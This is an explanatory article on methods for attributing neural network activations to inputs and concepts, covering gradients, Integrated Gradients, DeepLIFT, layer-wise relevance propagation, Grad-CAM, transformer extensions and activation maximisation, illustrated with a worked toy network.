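# Attributing neural network activations to inputs and concepts: methods, tests and limits

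## Activations, attributions and faithfulness

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by computing many intermediate values called activations. Anyone who has the network can read these values, but the numbers alone do not show how an activation relates to the input. Attribution methods are intended to show this. Some mark the part of the input responsible for an activation, while others match the activation to a concept that a person would recognise, such as fur or a wheel.

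A clinician may need to know whether a network's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and US law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for rejecting an applicant, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. In both cases, a convincing explanation that misrepresents the network could do more harm than no explanation. Judging whether a method misrepresents the network often requires distinguishing between the weights the network uses to extract a signal and the form that signal takes in the data.

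### A small network

A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation, and the list of its weights is its weight vector. Perhaps the most common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, also call the simplest. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

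Units form layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Take a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which might be the brightness of two pixels. Its first layer has two units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)

Its last layer computes one score for each of two classes:

cat = h₁ − h₂

dog = h₂ + 3

When x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, the sum inside h₁ is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The sum inside h₂ is −4 + 2 + 1 = −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. The cat score is therefore 5 and the dog score is 3.

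Such a class score is called a logit. A last step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, which here gives 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for dog. A good reason to explain the logit rather than the probability is that the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. If the dog score fell from 3 to 1, the probability of cat would rise to 0.98 even if the cat score stayed the same.

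The gradient of a score lists its slope for each input, which is how fast the score changes as that input changes. The slope is a sum over the paths from the input to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or nothing if it runs through a unit whose ReLU is at zero. For x₂ and the cat score, the path through h₁ contributes 3 × 1 = 3. The path through h₂ would contribute 2 × (−1) = −2, but h₂ is at zero, so it contributes nothing. The slope for x₂ is therefore 3, and the same calculation gives a slope of 1 for x₁.

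These slopes hold only near the current input. If x₂ rises from 1 to 2, the gradient predicts a cat score of 8, but the true score is 7 because h₂ becomes active once x₂ passes 1.5 and lowers the score.

Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers. A unit in such a layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, and the layer applies the same weight vector, or filter, at every position. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, the notes for a Stanford course, give the sizes for the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Its first layer has 96 filters, each of which covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours and so has 363 weights. Applying one filter at 55 by 55 positions produces a grid of 3,025 activations, called a channel. Researchers explaining a "unit" may mean a single neuron, at one position in the grid, or the whole channel. For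 a channel, they must also decide how to reduce the grid to one number.

### Three questions about one activation

A person studying an activation may want to know which inputs would change it, which part of the present input produced it, or what the unit responds to in general. These questions can have completely different answers, but the terms used for them have not always been distinct. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on images that show what units respond to, notes that others had used the term "feature visualization" for attribution.

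Sensitivity is how much an output changes in response to a small change in an input, and the gradient measures it. In the toy network, the cat score is three times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁. The original saliency maps show sensitivity, since they display the size of the gradient at each pixel.

Contribution measures how much each input supplies at its current value. In the sum inside h₁, x₁ supplies 4, x₂ supplies 3 and the bias subtracts 2. So x₁ contributes more than x₂, although the unit is less sensitive to it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give a financial example of the same reversal. Suppose that capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An extra dollar would return more in the second investment. But if an investor put 100,000 dollars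 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first would account for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars.

Sensitivity and contribution have different units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. The same paper uses the example of sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point where both inputs are zero. The output there is 1 and comes entirely from the cosine, yet the slope with respect to X₂ is 0. The slope with respect to X₁ is 1, even though the sine adds nothing to the output.

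The answer to a question about the present input can also be part of that input instead of a list of scores. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) call this part the signal, meaning the part of the data that carries information about the unit's output. For an image, the signal has colours and shapes like the image itself, whereas contributions form a heat map with one score per pixel. Back-projection methods, which carry an activation backwards through the layers, are designed to find the signal. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs one layer at a time, is designed to find contributions, as are methods that delete parts of the input and measure how the score changes. Kindermans and colleagues put gradients in a separate class because a gradient describes the operation the network performs on the data.

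Selectivity concerns which inputs activate a unit most strongly, and doesn't depend on any particular input. Among all inputs with the same Euclidean length as (4, 1), the one that activates h₁ most is roughly (1.3, 3.9). This is close to (4, 1) with its coordinates swapped, but it gives an activation of 11 instead of 5. Researchers can find such inputs by activation maximisation, or search a dataset for the examples with the highest activations. Concept directions and sparse autoencoders also address selectivity, but for a weighted combination of units instead of a single one.

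A unit's selectivity can differ greatly from what its activation signals about a particular image. One unit in *Feature Visualization* responds mainly to the texture of dog fur, but a photograph of a spoon also activates it. The label "dog fur" describes the unit fairly well, even though it is a poor description of what is in that photograph.

People understandably conflated these questions. When a single ReLU unit is active, its gradient with respect to the input is its weight vector, and the input that activates it most points in the same direction. In a deep network, the gradient changes from one input to the next, so the two directions need not match.

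### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes what the network computes, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged NLP researchers to stop conflating the two, and researchers in 2026 still define faithfulness in much the same way.

Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge heat maps by eye favour methods that highlight what they expect to see. Suppose a network detects boats by the water around them. A heat map that correctly highlights the water would look like a fault in the method, and most people would prefer one that wrongly highlights the hull.

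An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for a text classifier that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection to which words the classifier used.

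Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also rule out using labels in which people mark the correct evidence, because these record what a model ought to use, and an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. The argument is strong for networks trained on ordinary data, but weaker when an experimenter has built the data so that only one cue could have led to the answer.

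They also want to stop classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so the two will diverge on some input, and a determined critic will find it. They argue that it is better to establish how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to measure faithfulness. An attribution implies a prediction of how much the score will change if an input is altered, which can be tested by altering the input and running the network. For a given family of alterations, the attribution is faithful if the predicted and actual changes differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, and if training prepared the network for alterations of that kind. In the toy network, the gradient predicted a rise of 3 when x₂ went from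 1 to 2, but the score rose by 2, so the gradient passes this test with a tolerance of 1 and fails with a tolerance of 0.5. The condition about training matters because a network's output on an unfamiliar kind of input may have little to do with how it ordinarily operates.

### Why no answer key exists

Ideally, we would judge an attribution by comparing it with one known to be correct, but a network trained in the usual way doesn't come with one. The training data pair a photograph with the label "cat" but don't record which pixels or units should lead to that label. Training improves the network's labels without specifying how it should reach them. Madsen and colleagues see this as a reason to build the means of explanation into training from the start, as they did with their own language model.

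Since every weight in a network is open to view, it may seem that enough patience would settle the matter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, traces the difficulty to the fact that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. The toy network suggests that there is more to it than that. It has two inputs and no secrets, and still the contribution of x₂ to the cat score has no single value. With both inputs present the score is 5. With x₁ alone (x₂ at zero) it is 2, with x₂ alone it is −2, and with neither it is −1. Three reasonable rules then give three different accounts:

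| Rule for the contribution to the cat score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Input multiplied by gradient | 4 | 3 |
| Fall in the score when this input alone goes to zero | 7 | 3 |
| Rise in the score when this input joins an all-zero input | 3 | −1 |

Whether x₂ counts for or against "cat" depends on whether x₁ is already present. Every figure in the table correctly describes the network. Using zero to represent "absent" is a further convention, and a different value, such as mid-grey for a pixel, would give different figures. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score each input, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no method is free of such assumptions and ask authors to state theirs.

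A second difficulty is that real networks make mistakes. When a map highlights something absurd, the method may have failed, or the network may really have relied on it. Ancona and colleagues call this the main reason attributions are hard to evaluate.

Researchers have devised numerical measures to substitute for the missing answer, but these can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of three standard measures can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to another of the three. One of them, sufficiency, is the fall in the model's score when only the highlighted words remain, so a small fall is good. Another, comprehensiveness, is the fall when the highlighted words are removed, so a large fall is good. Suppose a film-review classifier gives 0.6 if "superb" or "wonderful" appears, with no extra for both, and adds 0.3 for "funny". A review with all three words scores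 0.9. An explanation that highlights only "superb" has a sufficiency of 0.3 and a comprehensiveness of 0, because "wonderful" makes up for the deletion. One that highlights only "funny" has a sufficiency of 0.6 and a comprehensiveness of 0.3. Sufficiency favours the first explanation and comprehensiveness the second, though neither measure is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to represent the model accurately does not settle such choices, and that the explanation's purpose has to help settle them.

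*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until someone resolves the problem of ground truth. That seems stricter than necessary, because a test can show that a method is bad even if passing it doesn't prove that a method is good. This only works if an explanation could fail the test, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires of any check.

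Several kinds of evidence can be used to evaluate these methods, and each can reveal things the others miss. Mathematical analysis derives what a method must return, either on a network simple enough to solve or across a whole class of networks. Randomisation tests replace the trained weights with random ones and check that the explanation changes. Experimenters can also plant the decisive evidence in the data, so that the correct answer is known, and check whether a method finds it. Interventions delete the inputs that an attribution ranks highest, or alter an activation inside the network, and measure the effect on the output. Experiments with people measure whether an explanation helps someone predict the network's behaviour or catch its errors. Their results are direct evidence of usefulness but, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg give, weak evidence of faithfulness.

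## Rules that carry an activation back to the input

Most attribution methods run the network forwards once, assign a starting value to the activation of interest, and carry that value back one layer at a time to the input. They differ in the arithmetic they use at each layer, especially at the ReLU.

The toy network's hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ + 1). When x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, the sums inside the ReLUs are 8 and 1, so both units are active and the cat score, h₁ − h₂, is 7.

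All the rules in this section use the same notation. Let aᵢ be the activation of unit i in one layer (or the input xᵢ, in the input layer), wᵢⱼ the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, and bⱼ the bias of unit j. Unit j computes the sum zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, and its activation is aⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ).

### Three treatments of the ReLU

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew saliency maps from the gradient. If gⱼ is the slope of the score with respect to aⱼ, the slopes one layer down are

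gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · mⱼ · gⱼ

where the mask mⱼ is 1 if zⱼ is positive and 0 otherwise. In the toy network, h₁ starts with a slope of 1 and h₂ with a slope of −1. Both are active, so x₁ receives 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 and x₂ receives 3 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 1.

For a colour image, the map shows the largest absolute slope among each pixel's three colour values. Simonyan and colleagues read it as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, which follows from the definition of a slope. They also expected those pixels to lie on the object, but that is a guess about classifiers, and it would be wrong for a network that recognises boats by the water.

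Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, started instead from the idea of running the network in reverse. Their DeconvNet keeps one activation, sets the rest of its layer to zero, and repeats three steps down to the pixels. It first undoes max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, by putting the value back where the maximum was. It then sets negative values to zero, because the activations it is trying to reconstruct are never negative. Finally, it applies flipped versions of the layer's filters.

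Simonyan and colleagues compared these steps with the gradient and found that the unpooling and the filtering are identical. Only the ReLU differs. DeconvNet sets mⱼ to 1 when the backward signal gⱼ is positive, whatever the unit did on the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed, requires both gⱼ and zⱼ to be positive. Here are the three results for the cat score, each with a starting value of 1:

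| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sums in h₁, h₂ | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 5, −1 | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (4, 2) | 8, 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (0, 0) | −2, 1 | (1, −2) | (1, 3) | (0, 0) |

The DeconvNet column never changes because its mask depends only on the weights above. In a network without max-pooling, the input can therefore affect only the overall scale of the result, and only if the starting value is the activation itself. Springenberg and colleagues, whose network had no pooling, used this to draw what units in the lowest layers respond to without reference to any image. In higher layers, the same procedure gave no recognisable structure. They suggested that no single pattern activates these units most, so a reconstruction has to be tied to a particular image. DeconvNet does this through the pooling positions, and Guided Backpropagation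 does it through the forward mask.

Zeiler and Fergus said their projections show "what input pattern originally caused a given activation". In one case, the image patches that most activated a channel had little in common, but the projections highlighted grass in the background of each. Springenberg and colleagues made a similar claim for Guided Backpropagation, and explained that blocking negative signals removes units that lower the activation under study. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) pointed out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that both methods can therefore miss inputs that count against a class. At (4, 2), for example, h₂ is active and lowers the cat score by 1, but neither method shows this.

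Both claims also assume that the weights used to detect a pattern can also be used to reconstruct it. Kindermans and colleagues questioned this even for linear models. Their method, PatternNet, replaces the weights with directions estimated from data.

### Averaging the gradient

The gradient times input rule multiplies each slope by the input's value, which turns sensitivity into a kind of contribution. It gives 4 × 2 = 8 for x₁ and 2 × 1 = 2 for x₂. These add up to 10, but the score is 7 because the two biases account for the remaining −3. According to Ancona and colleagues, the multiplication was first used to make attribution maps sharper.

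The slopes can still jump from one input to the next. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(x + noiseₖ)

With noise of standard deviation 1 on both inputs, h₂ switches off in about a third of the copies, and the averaged slopes are about 1.67 and 1.64 instead of 2 and 1. The same averaging can be applied to other gradient methods. *SmoothGrad* reports that it made the maps of two of them more visually coherent, which is evidence of plausibility. Whether to report the average depends on whether the question is about this input or a region around it.

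Noise helps little when the output has levelled off. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and its slope with respect to each input is 0. Deleting either input alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to keep it at 1. But deleting both would reduce it to 0, so the inputs must together be responsible for it.

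Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, which represents the absence of any evidence:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The toy network's baseline here is (0, 0). On the straight line from there to (4, 2), h₂ is always active, but h₁ becomes active only after the first fifth. The slopes are (1, −2) for that first fifth and (2, 1) for the rest, so their averages over the whole line are 1.8 and 0.4. Multiplying these averages by 4 and 2 gives contributions of 7.2 and 0.8.

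These add up to 8, the difference between the score at the input, 7, and the score at the baseline, −1. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for any baseline. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct figure, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

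The choice of baseline matters more than the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image. But with a black baseline, any black pixel in the input has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets no credit, even if the network relies on its being black. To avoid this in a related method, *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) uses each image's mean colour as the reference.

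Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients from axioms, and claimed that it is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. The original paper also offers a more practical argument, based on a chemistry network. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to find a design flaw that made the network treat those atoms identically. They also said that the method leaves out interactions between inputs and the logic that combines them.

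### Differences from a reference

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a reference, but needs only one backward pass. It records every activation on both inputs. If Δ stands for the difference between the two runs, the rule replaces the ReLU's slope with the ratio Δaⱼ/Δzⱼ:

mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (Δaⱼ/Δzⱼ) · mⱼ

Here mᵢ is a multiplier that serves as the slope, and the contribution of input i is Δxᵢ × mᵢ. With (0, 0) as the reference, the sum inside h₁ rises from −2 to 8 and its activation from 0 to 8, so the ratio is 0.8. The sum inside h₂ is 1 for both the reference and the actual input, which would make the ratio 0/0, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary slope, 1. The multipliers are then 1.8 and 0.4, and the contributions are 7.2 and 0.8, the same as with Integrated Gradients.

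The two methods always agree in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a linear output, because Δaⱼ/Δzⱼ is the average slope of the ReLU along the straight line. In deeper networks they can differ, because the average of a product does not always equal the product of the averages. Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT to be a good approximation of the other method in most cases, but not in recurrent networks that multiply activations together.

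Shrikumar and colleagues also wanted to avoid sudden jumps in the scores. For a single unit ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input gives x a score of zero when x is just below 10 and slightly more than 10 when x is just above it, with −10 going to the bias. DeepLIFT's score for x rises smoothly from zero as x passes 10.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. In one of their examples, the first network computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and the second computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). Their outputs are equal for every input, and at (3, 1) both are 1. For that input, Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same values for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. This is a serious fault if the attributions are meant to explain the function,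 but less clearly a fault if they are meant to explain how a particular network computes it.

A second disagreement concerns inputs whose effects depend on each other. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the reference for both is zero, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's basic rule give all the credit to the 1. Shrikumar and colleagues considered that misleading, because both inputs matter to a minimum, and added a rule called RevealCancel that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Sundararajan and colleagues thought that preferring an even split was somewhat subjective.

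### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to divide a prediction into the contributions of single pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score itself, here 7, and calls it relevance. Under the basic z rule, each unit passes its relevance Rⱼ down in proportion to what each input supplied to its sum:

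Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The cat score is 8 − 1, so h₁ gets a relevance of 8 and h₂ gets −1. The sum inside h₁ is 4 + 6 − 2, so x₁ gets 4, x₂ gets 6 and the bias gets −2. The sum inside h₂ is −4 + 4 + 1 = 1, but its relevance is −1, so each term changes sign and x₁ gets 4, x₂ gets −4 and the bias gets −1. In total, x₁ gets 8 and x₂ gets 2.

Those are the figures for gradient times input, and they have to be. Suppose that every unit j in some layer has a relevance equal to its activation times its slope, aⱼgⱼ, as the score does at the top. The rule then gives

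Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · gⱼ

For a ReLU, aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not, which is also the ReLU's derivative. The relevance Rᵢ therefore equals the activation times the gradient, aᵢgᵢ, at every layer down to the input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reported this equivalence for piecewise-linear activations. Sarpong and Commey state it for ReLU networks without biases, but it also holds with biases if each bias keeps its share of the relevance.

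It fails for other nonlinear functions. A sigmoid unit outputs about 0.5 when its sum is near zero, so with a sum of 0.01 the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP gave no meaningful attributions in such networks. Even with ReLUs, the rule divides by zero at h₂ if the denominator omits the bias, because the inputs sum to −4 + 4 = 0. The usual remedy, the ε rule, moves the denominator slightly away from zero, which loses a little relevance.

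Other LRP rules treat positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives the alpha-beta rule in full:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺/Pⱼ − β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻/Nⱼ ) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

The superscripts pick out the size of a positive or a negative contribution, and Pⱼ and Nⱼ are the totals of each, including the bias. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count, which is the z-plus rule. The whole relevance of 7 then goes to h₁, and x₁ and x₂ divide it in the ratio 4 to 6. The results for the cat score now differ widely:

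| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Remainder of the score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP-z | 8 | 2 | −3, from the biases |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 7.2 | 0.8 | −1, the score at the baseline |
| LRP, z-plus | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| LRP, α = 2 and β = 1 | 18.2 | 5.6 | −16.8, from the biases |

The z-plus rule reverses the ranking of the two inputs because it leaves out h₂, the unit through which x₂ lowers the "cat" score. The values it assigns to the inputs still add up to exactly that score, so a matching total doesn't show that a rule includes all the evidence.

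The main justification for z-plus is deep Taylor decomposition. A Taylor decomposition picks a nearby point where a function is zero and credits each input with the function's slope with respect to that input, times the input's distance from that point. Finding a suitable point for a whole network is hard, so *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) does it for one neuron at a time. For h₁, shrinking the inputs from (4, 2) to (0.8, 0.4) brings the sum to zero. The distances are 3.2 and 1.6, and multiplying them by the slopes, 1 and 3, gives 3.2 and 4.8, which is the same 4 to 6 ratio as under z-plus.

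The theory depends on the choice of zero point and produces maps with no negative values. It assumes that there is no negative evidence, which Ancona and colleagues found did not hold for their tasks. The theory also did not derive the general alpha-beta rule. *Playing the Network Backward* now derives it by treating the backward pass as a game between two players.

Researchers often use different rules for different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied the ε rule to the last, fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers below it. The name "LRP" therefore doesn't fully describe how a map was made.

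### Starting and stopping inside the network

All of these rules can start from a hidden unit instead of a class score. The researcher puts the starting value on that unit, gives the other units in its layer a starting value of zero, and ignores the layers above. For h₁ at (4, 2), the gradient is (1, 3), gradient times input gives 4 and 6, and Integrated Gradients gives 3.2 and 4.8, which add up to the activation of 8.

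Zeiler and Fergus designed their method to carry a hidden unit's activation back to the input, as did Springenberg and colleagues, and Shrikumar and colleagues define DeepLIFT for any target neuron. For a channel, the researcher can start from one position, as Zeiler and Fergus did with each of the nine strongest activations, or from the sum over all positions. For a weighted combination of units, the researcher can use the weights as starting values. An inactive ReLU unit has zero gradient and zero relevance, but the researcher can start from its weighted input sum, before the ReLU, to see what keeps it inactive.

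The backward pass can also stop early. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, goes back only to the last convolutional layer, where they expected the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. For each channel k, it averages the slope of the score over all positions to get a weight cₖ. The map is then

L = ReLU( Σₖ cₖAₖ )

where Aₖ is the channel's grid of activations. Suppose one channel has activations of 6 on the left of the image and 0 on the right, with a weight of 0.5, while another has 1 and 4, with a weight of −0.5. The left scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The right scores 0 − 2 = −2, which the ReLU changes to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only regions that favour the class, and negative ones probably belong to other classes.

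For the networks in the Grad-CAM paper, the map is 14 by 14 and is stretched to cover the image. This assumes that each position in a late layer still corresponds to the same place in the picture. The paper's main claim was that Grad-CAM distinguishes classes. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same picture for both labels, whereas Grad-CAM marked the cat for one and the dog for the other. Multiplying the two maps gives Guided Grad-CAM, which has finer detail but, like Guided Backpropagation, cannot show negative evidence. Grad-CAM can again start from any differentiable activation, such as the one for a word in a caption.

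### Attention and normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, contain two operations, attention and LayerNorm, that these rules were not made for. A transformer represents each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) as a list of numbers. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It scores how well one token's query matches another's key, turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. The attention weights are themselves activations, so the layer multiplies one activation by another. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation.

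*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Gradient times input gives the wrong total relevance at both. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 6, the product is 3, but the rule credits 3 to the weight and another 3 to the value, which doubles the total. LayerNorm turns any pair whose first number is larger, such as (4, 2), into (1, −1). Small changes to the pair therefore leave the output the same, so the gradients are zero and all the relevance vanishes.

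Its remedy, according to *Playing the Network Backward*, is to hold the attention weights and the LayerNorm statistics fixed at their values from the forward pass. Each layer is then linear, and the ordinary LRP rules apply. The value now receives the full 3. In the LayerNorm example, the standard deviation becomes a constant 1. The first output, 1, is half of 4 minus half of 2, so the two inputs receive 2 and −1, which add up to the output.

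This doesn't explain why the network attended to a token at all. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also carries relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. When two activations are multiplied, each gets half the relevance, or 1.5 in the example. At the softmax, a straight-line approximation can replace the function. If two attention scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the larger weight receives a relevance of 1, the approximation passes about 0.24 to the first score and leaves the rest in a constant term, much as a bias would. *AttnLRP* claims that its method is the first to attribute both inputs and hidden activations of a whole transformer faithfully with about as much computation as one backward pass.

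In code, the method is again a modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input multiplied by a gradient with altered local slopes, the form Ancona and colleagues found for LRP and DeepLIFT in 2017. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the usual choice for a smooth activation function such as GELU is to pass relevance through unchanged. The same paper reports that early implementations used LRP only inside the attention blocks and skipped the ordinary layers between them.

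*Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier versions of LRP ignored positional encoding, the information a transformer uses to locate each token in the sequence, and so lost part of the relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of elementary operations that software already records for computing gradients, so users don't have to write rules for each new architecture. *HiLRP* (2026) reduces the many forms of attention to four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two activations, normalisations or gates, and sums over a chosen set of tokens. Each kind has its own rule, and for normalisations the rule holds the denominator fixed.

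*MambaLIFT* (2026) extends DeepLIFT to a vision model that replaces attention with a running state updated at each step of a sequence. An input can affect every later state, so the method must carry its contributions back through time. It gives LayerNorm's scale its own contribution instead of freezing it. *MambaLIFT* proves that the contributions add up to the change in the score, but calls this an accounting property that does not establish faithfulness.

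Simpler rules remain in use alongside more complete ones. In 2026, *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* applied AttnLRP's software to a vision transformer but held the queries and keys constant, because this preserved the total relevance substantially better than the even split. That choice is reasonable for mapping where the information came from, but the resulting map cannot show which tokens caused the network to attend there.

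Models that write out their reasoning raise a further problem, because much of the credit for an answer goes to words the model has just generated. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, address it with VTRACE, which scores the direct influence of each token on each later one and then adds up all the indirect routes. If W is the table of direct scores, scaled so that the largest is about 1, and γ sets how much longer routes count, the total is

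γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because influence only runs forwards through the text. In one example, the important evidence was an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following the single strongest route ranked it 51st, and adding up all the routes ranked it 2nd.

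## Activation maximisation and the images it produces

Unlike the backward rules, which explain the activation that a particular input has produced, activation maximisation searches for the input that activates a unit most. It therefore addresses the unit's selectivity.

### Gradient ascent on the input

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, posed the search as an optimisation problem. They kept the trained weights fixed and looked for

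x* = arg max h(x), with ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the unit's weighted input sum, including the bias, and ρ is a fixed length for the input. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, leaves out the condition on length. Some limit is still necessary, because the sum inside a linear unit can grow without end as the pixel values grow.

The search runs as follows:

1. Start with random pixel values.
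2. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to length ρ, which Erhan and colleagues set to the average length of the training images.
5. Repeat until the activation hardly rises.

The toy network's cat score, h₁ − h₂, illustrates the steps. At (4, 1), the score is 5 and the gradient is (1, 3). Adding half the gradient gives (4.5, 2.5), and rescaling to the original length gives about (3.6, 2.0), where the score is 6.21. Unit h₂ is now active, so the gradient changes to (2, 1). Further steps end near (3.7, 1.8), where the score is 6.22. This input points in the same direction as the gradient, so another step would only lengthen it, and rescaling would undo that.

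For a first-layer unit, the solution points in the same direction as the weight vector, so the image shows the filter, which need not look like anything in the data.

Erhan and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of network, using handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. Although a third-layer unit's activation could have many local maxima, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. When they tested each pattern on all the units in the layer, it mostly activated its own unit. But with 20 by 20 pixel patches, the search no longer settled on one solution, and the researchers suspected that it had worked earlier because the data were simple.

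### From noise to recognisable images

In larger networks trained on photographs, the plain search produces what looks like noise. *Feature Visualization* describes these images as full of high-frequency patterns, or sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. It describes the patterns as closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Nobody fully understands why the patterns form, but pooling and convolutions that skip positions seem to contribute. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row covers every second pixel twice and the others once. The gradient tends to be larger at the pixels the filter covers twice, and repeated steps build this difference up into a checkerboard.

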